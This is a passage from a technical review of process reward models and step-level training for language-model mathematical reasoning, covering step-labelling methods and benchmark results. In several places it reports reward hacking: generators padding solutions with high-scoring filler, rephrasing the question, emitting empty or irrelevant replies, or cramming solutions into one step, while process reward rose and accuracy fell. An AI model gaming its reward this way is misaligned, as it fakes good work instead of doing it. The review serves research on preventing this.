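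$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards, usually 1 for text and images. The best policy for the new reward is then also the best policy for the old one, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse: for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

When $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel along the trajectory and leave only $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. With the potential set to zero at the end, every output for a given prompt receives the same adjustment, $-\Phi(\text{start})$. Suppose the potential is a rough estimate of the chance of success, and it goes from 0.3 at the start to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0 at the end. The added rewards are $+0.3$, $-0.1$ and $-0.5$, which sum to $-0.3$. A correct solution, whose original reward is 1, now scores 0.7 in total and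 an incorrect one scores $-0.3$, so the gap between them is still 1. Adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change the KL-penalised optimum either.

A bonus for each correct step fails the test because the bonus is never subtracted at the end. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each correct step earns 0.1. A correct solution in 5 steps scores 1.5, and a solution with 18 correct steps and a wrong answer scores 1.8. Even if the step labels are accurate, training will favour long solutions, including ones padded with extra steps. Ng and colleagues mention a system that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles, because it earned rewards for moving towards its goal and received no penalty for moving away.

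The same distinction applies to Monte Carlo step labels, which estimate the quality of a step as the fraction of continuations sampled from it that reach the right answer. Suppose a wrong solution has labels 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and a right one has labels 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Adding up the labels gives 2.4 for the wrong solution and 2.3 for the right one, because the sum counts the same chance of success again at each step. Adding up the changes in the labels, from a starting chance of 0.5, gives $-0.5$ for the wrong solution and $+0.5$ for the right one.

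Jia and colleagues prove the general version. The first kind of reward is a Q-function, the expected total reward after taking an action, and they construct a case where maximising it loses at least a third of the achievable reward. The second kind is an advantage function, which subtracts the expected total reward before the action from the Q-function. Using the advantage function of any fixed policy as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For text, where the next state is the old text plus the new step, this substitution is potential-based shaping with the expected reward as the potential.

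Shaping is a relatively safe way to use a biased step grader. If the grader serves only as a fixed potential and the outcome reward stays in place, its errors can slow training but can't change which policy is best. This guarantee assumes that training credits each step with all later rewards as well as its own. The shaping terms from step $t$ onward then add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline, much like the predictor that PPO trains. If a method gives each step only its immediate reward, the terms don't cancel this way and the guarantee no longer applies.

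Shaping also needs a sequence of states. Reasoning steps, tokens and denoising steps all provide one, and a potential could score the partly denoised latent after each denoising step. The patches of an image form at the same time, so there is no order in which one patch's reward could cancel another's. Separate patch rewards therefore replace the original objective with a new one, and the result can be only as good as the match between the combined patch scores and people's judgement of the whole image.

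## Labelling the steps of a reasoning chain

Researchers began labelling the steps of worked solutions because a score for the final answer can reward wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it doesn't show where the reasoning failed when the answer is wrong.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a correct answer reached through faulty steps. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly works out that he uses six a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but it still reaches the correct answer of 12, so an outcome label marks the whole solution as correct.

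In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions from twelve open models for faulty steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share was 18.8% on MATH and higher on two harder sets, at 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones may make fewer such errors.

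The second shortcoming appears in another of their examples, which asks for a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° in its first two steps. The third step uses $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, which has the wrong sign, so the final answer is wrong. An outcome label counts against the two correct steps as much as against the third.

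*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed provides little information. If 90% of attempts fail, the label "wrong" carries about 0.15 bits. If nine steps are equally likely to contain the first error, learning which one does adds another 3.2 bits.

### Final answers and reasoning errors in 2022

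Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters find at least one wrong step in the model's solution.

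For outcome feedback, the model generated solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. For process feedback, it imitated the full written solutions that come with GSM8K. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
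| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training lead to similar rates of final-answer error, although outcome feedback needs only one to four tokens of human-written text per question, while written solutions take hundreds. The rates of reasoning error differ much more, but they are rough estimates. The 19.8% figure is the midpoint between 7.9%, the rate when both raters had to find an error, and 31.7%, the rate when one was enough.

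The process reward model was barely better than the outcome reward model because the outcome model had also learned to judge steps, even though it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

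This result may not carry over to other tasks. In grade-school arithmetic, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so a correct answer is good evidence that the steps are correct. The comparison was also small, as raters had labelled only 1,560 solutions for the process reward model. That model started from the outcome model's parameters, so the two were not independent.

### PRM800K and the first-error rule

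Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), the harder MATH problems and far more labels. Their labellers read model-written solutions one step at a time and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps included those that were technically valid but slightly misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

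For nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, a rule similar to one Uesato and colleagues had used. This avoids having to judge the steps that follow a mistake. If a solution has miscalculated $x$ as 2 instead of 3, later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value, and it is unclear whether to call them correct. Where no answer key exists, stopping early also means that labelling the steps takes about as much work as labelling the outcome, because a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to know whether a solution is right.

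When labelling stops at the first mistake, the labels give no information about later steps. A mistake followed by ten sensible steps gets the same label as one followed by nonsense. Developers then have to decide how to treat the unlabelled steps. Uesato and colleagues counted them all as incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does the same when evaluating its reward model, but acknowledges that this may not reflect how reasoning proceeds.

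Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. It also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers, so only 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

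"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested reward models with best-of-N selection. It sampled many solutions to each problem, picked the one the reward model scored highest and checked the final answer. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the correct final answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

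These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels. The outcome reward model had trained on about ten times as many solutions, which were a random sample and not a selection of convincing failures. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models, using the large process reward model as a stand-in for human labellers. Three small reward models trained on identical solutions with different labels:

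- step labels from the large reward model, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the same large model, "correct" only if it found no faulty step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checking.

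Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two whole-solution labels is the fair baseline. Outcome feedback more naturally means checking the answer, but this rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, a weakness they think MATH may exaggerate. They prefer the large model's labels but leave readers to decide.

Lightman and colleagues' preference seems right for a developer choosing a granularity. The first two reward models learn from the same judgements about which solutions contain an error, so the gap between them comes from knowing where the first error is. The gap between the second and third comes from rejecting right answers with bad reasoning, which a more careful whole-output grader could do without labelling steps. Both gaps concern how well a reward model selects solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward models to train the generator.

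"Let's Verify Step by Step" explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final-answer accuracy. In its scaling curves, a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and step labels gain an advantage as their number grows.

### Monte Carlo step labels

Human step labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the markers with sampling. They cut a solution off after step $i$ and have a language model, the completer, finish it $N$ times. With final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the known right answer $a^*$, the step gets one of two labels:

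$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the problem is to add up the even numbers from 2 to 40, and a step states that there are 19 of them, when there are 20. The developer samples eight continuations. Five multiply 19 by the average, 21, and get 399. The other three ignore the count, compute $20 \times 21$ and get the right answer, 420. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, which means correct, even though the step is false.

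The soft label is also imprecise. If the true chance of success is $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which is about 0.17 here. A 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.69. Halving the standard error takes 32 continuations, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 94. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled some 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step. At six steps per solution, that comes to about 21 million continuations.

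Hard labels have a different problem. The chance that at least one of $N$ continuations succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows, however small $p$ is:

| True chance of success from the step | Labelled correct, $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Each entry in the table is a false-positive rate if the step is false, and a true-positive rate if the step is sound but the rest of the problem is hard. Sampling more continuations therefore reduces false negatives but increases false positives. This fits the results of Wang, Li and colleagues, who checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations and became less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the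 human labels as the number of continuations increased.

### Why the chance of success is not correctness

Even with unlimited sampling, a Monte Carlo label would measure something different from a human marker's label. It estimates how likely the model completing the solution is to reach the right answer from a given step, which depends on the problem, the model and all the text so far, and only partly on whether that step is true.

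A false step can score well because the completer corrects it or because a second mistake cancels it out. Correct opening steps on an olympiad problem can score zero because the completer never finishes the solution correctly. A true but irrelevant step doesn't change the score.

The label also depends on the completer. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human judgement, and that a completer whose training had excluded the test questions did much worse. Zheng and colleagues add that such labels may not transfer to solutions written by other models.

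If a developer cares only about right answers, the chance of success may be the more useful quantity. It estimates the Q-function from the previous section, where the appropriate reward was the change in the label from one step to the next. Using the label as a measure of a step's correctness causes problems.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the best way to combine step scores when choosing among solutions depended on how the steps were labelled. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one worked best for reward models trained on human or judge labels, but using the last score alone worked better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. In those models, the last score already estimates the chance of a right answer, so multiplying it by earlier estimates counts much of the same evidence again.

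### A language model as judge

A developer can also prompt a language model to read the solution and check each step. This takes one pass per solution instead of dozens of continuations, and the model assesses correctness directly. It mislabels steps when it gets the mathematics wrong.

ProcessBench measures how large these errors are. It has 3,400 solutions, and a grader must either name the first faulty step or declare the whole solution sound. Let $a$ be its accuracy on faulty solutions and $b$ its accuracy on sound ones. The score is their harmonic mean,

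$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A grader that approves everything has $a=0$, so it scores zero. The reference labels are imperfect. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which experts failed to agree, about 30% of the total, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

Judges tend to be lenient. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from their own team at Alibaba. It correctly passed 97% of sound GSM8K solutions and 91% of sound Omni-MATH ones, but it located the first error in only 63% of faulty GSM8K solutions and 37% of faulty Omni-MATH ones. This error is systematic, so more labels can't average it out, and it grows with problem difficulty.

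*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in its judge. It trains a process reward model from a language model's judgements, without human labels. That model's F1 was 8 points higher than the judge's on GSM8K and 14 points higher on OlympiadBench, so the underlying model can detect more than a judge's raw verdicts show.

### Comparing the sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. The comparison between the judge and one of the Monte Carlo datasets is the cleanest because their labels cover the same 860,000 solutions. PRM800K and Math-Shepherd contain different solutions.

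| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH accuracy, faulty / sound | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 30% / 86% | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22% / 95% | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, same solutions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12% / 54% | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4% / 95% | 64.3% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest examples. They cover only MATH problems, but their advantage held on the harder sets. On grade-school problems, though, the larger Monte Carlo dataset did best, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. This is probably because a completer that can nearly always finish an easy problem will usually fail only when the steps it starts from contain an error.

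On Omni-MATH, the same Monte Carlo model found the first error in 12% of faulty solutions. These solutions average 8.6 steps, so picking a step at random would do about as well. The model also flagged errors in nearly half of the error-free solutions. One would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems had been labelled "wrong" because the completer couldn't finish the solution correctly, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

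The last column, for which each reward model chose among eight solutions, roughly reverses the ranking. The Monte Carlo model did best, though the differences are small and no model beat a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N selection is a misleading test of step grading because it checks only final answers. A reward model that marks down a correct answer reached through faulty steps gains nothing on this test and may score lower.

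They also tested the models on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps. The model trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 3.8% of these, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. This helps explain why Wang, Li and colleagues had reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K, since that comparison relied on best-of-N selection. Wang, Li and colleagues also used solutions from models quite unlike the GPT-4 model behind PRM800K, and had about four times as much data.

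#### Filtering by agreement

Monte Carlo labels and judges make different kinds of mistakes, so a label is more likely to be correct when both agree on it. If two graders each get 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of labels, and about 6% of those will be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to err on the same steps.

Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo method and the judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the 860,000. A reward model trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The filter probably discards hard or ambiguous solutions most often, which would leave fewer of them to train a reward model on.

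Zhang and colleagues then used 3 million examples to test how to turn eight continuations into a label. The best cut-off was the most lenient, which counts a step as wrong only if all eight continuations fail. Soft and hard labels performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The researchers think that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps by giving many correct steps scores below 1. They used hard labels and the agreement filter for their final reward models, which reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

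*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* introduces a newer automatic label that favours steps that move a model towards the known answer, and reports higher ProcessBench scores than with Monte Carlo labels. But the label still measures progress towards an answer, so some of the objections above apply to it too.

### Exact labels from planning problems

In some artificial problems, a program can grade every step without sampling or judgement. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, routing parcels or the Tower of Hanoi. A formal language specifies the starting state, the permitted actions and the goal. At each state, their program grades several random actions. It then moves on by taking the first action of a shortest plan, which a separate planner works out. The grades have five levels:

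| Reward | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The action is impossible in this state |
| 0.25 | The goal is now out of reach |
| 0.5 | The shortest way to the goal now leads back through an earlier state |
| 0.75 | The action is valid but not part of any shortest plan |
| 1 | The action is part of a shortest plan |

In one puzzle, an agent must switch off the lights in several rooms, and each door breaks after the agent walks through it. Leaving a lit room by its last working door is labelled 0.25, because the agent can't return. A Monte Carlo label would estimate this from failed continuations and could confuse an unreachable goal with a difficult one. The planner is guaranteed to find the shortest plan, so its labels have no sampling error. It also runs on ordinary processors. Templates turn the actions into sentences, producing about 985,000 graded steps from 14,700 problems.

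The labels are exact only for the puzzles, and their scale is a design choice. A valid detour scores below 1 even though it contains no error, so the reward mixes correctness with efficiency. The template sentences also read quite differently from a model's own reasoning. A reward model trained only on the puzzles did worse on ProcessBench than those trained on mathematical solutions, so Pisano and Navigli recommend training on a mix of both.

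Adding puzzles helped less when the starting score was higher. It raised F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0 for Math-Shepherd, and from 60.6 to 62.9 for PRM800K. Further training on puzzles raised the score of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model only from 73.5 to 73.6.

Outside mathematics, the puzzles helped more consistently. On a benchmark of science, medicine and logic questions, average F1 rose from 27.6 to 33.5 for the PRM800K model and from 28.2 to 31.8 for the model from Zhang and colleagues. However, the mixed datasets were twice as large as the originals, so part of these gains could come simply from having more training data. Pisano and Navigli suggest that learning to check whether an action is allowed carries over to ordinary reasoning. In a sample of 100 cases, their models caught more unjustified assumptions as well as calculation errors.

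### Step judgements from outcome labels alone

The newest approach returns to outcome labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a grader with a method called TIPS. The grader reads a problem and a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if this final prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the step labels never affect the reward directly.

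GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token the grader wrote. If careful checking of the steps tends to produce better final verdicts, training will reinforce careful checking, and the step labels should improve too. Uesato and colleagues saw a related effect in 2022, when their outcome reward model turned out to track the correctness of steps. Unlike that model, the TIPS grader can reason at length before giving its judgment.

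TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 with 3,200 labelled solutions. The other figures in the table come from the same 2026 comparison.

| Grader | Source of training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | None | 79.3 |
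| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN | Monte Carlo | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | Human | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AutoPSV | 197,000 outcome labels | 45.3 |

The PRM800K reward model has an older base and scores steps without writing out any reasoning, so its position doesn't show that human labels are poor. The four rows for Qwen3-4B-Instruct (prompting, SCAN, AutoPSV and TIPS) are easier to compare. SCAN, a recent refinement of Monte Carlo labelling, left the model slightly worse than prompting alone. AutoPSV also learns from outcomes but doesn't have the grader write an explanation, and it did far worse than TIPS despite using about 60 times as many labels.

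Written reasoning seems essential to the gain. A first round of training improved the same instruct model's F1 by 0.7 points when it had to output its labels immediately, compared with 13.9 points when it could write out its reasoning first.

TIPS can also fail in a way that the outcome score doesn't show. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the outcome predictions quickly became more accurate, while the step judgements peaked early and then got worse. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to a shortcut: the model learns to predict that a solution is wrong without locating the error. A version of the model with stronger habits of step-by-step reasoning didn't deteriorate in this way. The paper suggests stopping training once outcome accuracy levels off and the written reasoning starts to get shorter. Some human step labels would still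 be useful for checking the step judgements.

The method helps less with agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many exchanges with tools or users. On a benchmark for finding the first error in a record of these exchanges, the 4-billion-parameter thinking model improved from 43.7% to 49.1%. Agents often fail because they never take a necessary action or gather too little evidence, in which case there may be no single faulty step to find.

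Better error detection also did little to improve the choice among finished solutions. The same thinking model's ProcessBench score rose by almost 25 points after TIPS, but its score when picking one of eight answers to each mathematics problem rose only from 72.8% with prompting alone to 73.3%.

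## Training a reasoning model on step scores

Step scores affect a generator only through the advantages that training computes from them, and the same scores can produce very different advantages. The usual method credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, because early steps influence later ones. This can teach the generator to write useless text even when the scores are accurate.

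The problem from the previous section, adding up the even numbers from 2 to 40, shows how this happens. Suppose a model writes the following solution:

1. The average of the numbers is (2 + 40) / 2 = 21.
2. There are 19 numbers.
3. The sum is the count times the average, or 19 × 21.
4. The answer is 399.

Only step 2 is false, since there are 20 numbers. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from it. A process reward model that scores from −1 to 1 might give the four steps 0.9, −0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The right answer is 420. For Monte Carlo step labels, suppose that six of eight continuations reach it from the question alone, seven of eight after step 1, three after step 2, one after step 3 and none after step 4.

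### Sums, minimums and changes in the chance of success

With step rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and no discounting, the usual sum form credits step $t$ with

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed a minimum form instead, in a method called PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

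Developers who train on the minimum step score reason that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Earlier steps are partly responsible for that step because they led the model to it, and later steps make no difference. Developers often also use the minimum to choose among finished solutions.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward progress. If $Q_t$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step $t$, the step earns

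$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

They call a model that predicts this change a process advantage verifier and add its output to the ordinary outcome reward. The table shows all three forms applied to the example, before training subtracts any baseline.

| Step | Score | Sum form | Minimum form | Chance of success, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average is 21 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.75, 0.875 | +0.125 |
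| 2. Count is 19 (false) | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.875, 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 3. Sum is 19 × 21 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.375, 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 4. Answer is 399 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.125, 0 | −0.125 |

Under the sum form, the later steps almost cancel the penalty for the false one, and the whole solution earns 0.8. The minimum form penalises the false step fully, but it penalises the correct first step just as much. An outcome reward would also penalise both steps, so the minimum form differs from it mainly in not penalising the steps after the mistake. Using the change in the chance of success as the reward gives step 1 a positive score, as the sum form does, but gives step 2 a much larger penalty. It also penalises steps 3 and 4, which contain no new error, because each makes the model less likely to go back and correct the count.

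PURE needs little new code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then sums the results as usual. With $T=0.1$, the value in the experiments, step 2 of the example gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the sums come out almost exactly as in the minimum column.

### How padding pays

Suppose the model opens the same wrong solution with five sentences that restate the question, each true and scored 0.9. The sum rises from 0.8 to 5.3. A correct four-step solution with 0.9 for every step gets 3.6, so training would favour the padded wrong answer. Under the minimum form, the padded solution still gets −0.8 and the correct one gets 0.9. Under the third form, each extra sentence earns nothing because restating the question leaves the chance of success at 0.75.

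Cheng and colleagues saw this happen in training. In one of their examples, a solution has three introductory steps with high scores, followed by six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. The sum form made the introduction more likely and the wrong steps less likely, which taught the model to plan without solving anything. Their sum-form runs collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that summing also compounds the reward model's errors.

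Setlur and colleagues saw another form of padding. When they rewarded each step by a strong model's chance of solving the problem from that point, instead of by how much the step changed that chance, the generator learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. The strong model could solve the problem from any rephrasing, so every rephrasing earned a high reward.

The minimum form has the opposite weakness of favoring short solutions, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution will contain at least one 65% of the time. PURE runs that relied on the process reward model alone eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's architecture. It reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't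 take into account that no solution follows.

The baseline can create a length bias too. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other solutions' average reward per step from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions both have a total of 0.5, a two-step solution gets 0.3 and a five-step one gets 0. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to compare.

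### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from the previous section, then used that model to train three generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared the process reward with a reward for correct final answers, and with a mixture in which only about 800 of the problems had known answers.

| Generator | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores, with answers for 10% of problems |
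|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The figures are average accuracies over five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3, but the five scores in their table average 48.3, the same as with final answers only. The mixture's 5-point lead on that model comes almost entirely from one 40-question competition set, where it scored 82.5% and both pure methods scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0, against 45.3 for final answers only. For the other two generators, the lead is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

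The gain in speed was clearer. Runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps. But the table reports only the best checkpoint of each run, so it omits later drops in accuracy. With step scores alone, reward hacking began around training step 270, and the process reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable in the main experiments.

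In one test of the mixture with doubled process rewards, the generator began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the process reward model penalised the repetition, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

### Whose chance of success to measure

A chance of success depends on the model that continues the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. The obvious prover is the generator itself, but then the step reward adds nothing to the average update. Write $\pi$ for the generator and $\mu$ for the prover. The combined reward for a step is

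$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$$

where $Q^\pi$ stands for the outcome reward and $\alpha$ is a weight. The advantage $A^\pi$ equals $Q^\pi$ minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen step, and subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average update. With $\mu = \pi$, the combined reward therefore gives the same average update as the outcome reward alone, multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from nearly anywhere and so hardly distinguishes good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover has the same problem because it fails from nearly anywhere. Setlur and colleagues often use a prover that makes $K$ attempts with the generator and succeeds if any attempt is right, so a $p$ chance of success becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose one step leaves the generator with a 5% chance of success and another leaves it with 15%. The gap between them is 10 percentage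 points for $K=1$, 29 for $K=4$, 19 for $K=32$ and about 0.1 for $K=128$. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, $K=4$ worked best.

Each step gets only its own change, not the later ones, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. In return, a good step can earn a reward even if the solution fails. With $\alpha=3$, step 1 of the example gets +0.375 although the final answer is wrong, whereas an outcome reward would give it no such credit. Setlur and colleagues think this helps the generator explore. Their trained models solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

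Training Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH with step scores raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and matched the outcome-only result with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled process rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, so the prover doesn't need to be better than the model it helps to train.

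The sixfold saving does not include the computation used for labelling. Setlur and colleagues sampled 20 continuations for each of more than 300,000 partial solutions per generator, or at least 6 million continuations. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions. Continuations are shorter than full solutions and a developer can reuse the labels, but for a single run the labelling took far more sampling than it saved. Higher final accuracy is a better reason to label steps, if outcome-only training can't reach that accuracy by running longer.

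### Implicit step rewards

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ to judge whether solutions are right, using the log-ratio from DPO as its score. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

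Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards is high for right solutions and low for wrong ones. The token rewards come from splitting up that sum. The theorem by Jia and colleagues also relied on fitting step rewards to recorded totals, but its guarantee is weak for text. Unlike an allocation map, this method can give both positive and negative rewards within one solution.

In each round, PRIME samples four solutions per problem, checks their final answers, and drops problems that are too easy or too hard. It updates the reward model on the remaining solutions, then trains the generator on the token rewards and the outcome reward together. Updating the reward model throughout the run was essential. A reward model trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples was accurate at first but got steadily worse as the generator changed. One that began as a copy of the initial generator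 and was updated during the run became more accurate.

After 240 training steps from the same starting model, the model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the model trained on outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only training in 40% of the steps. Each step took about 680 seconds with PRIME and 530 without, so the total time to reach that reward was about half. The gain was smaller when the training algorithm was GRPO, with accuracy rising only from 36.1% to 37.8%.

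It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from finer granularity. Let $v_\phi(y_{<t})$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$, $v_\phi(y)$ the sum over the whole solution, and $r_o$ the outcome reward. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the same numbers, as a baseline and as rewards:

$$A_t = r_o - v_\phi(y_{<t}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t = r_o + v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

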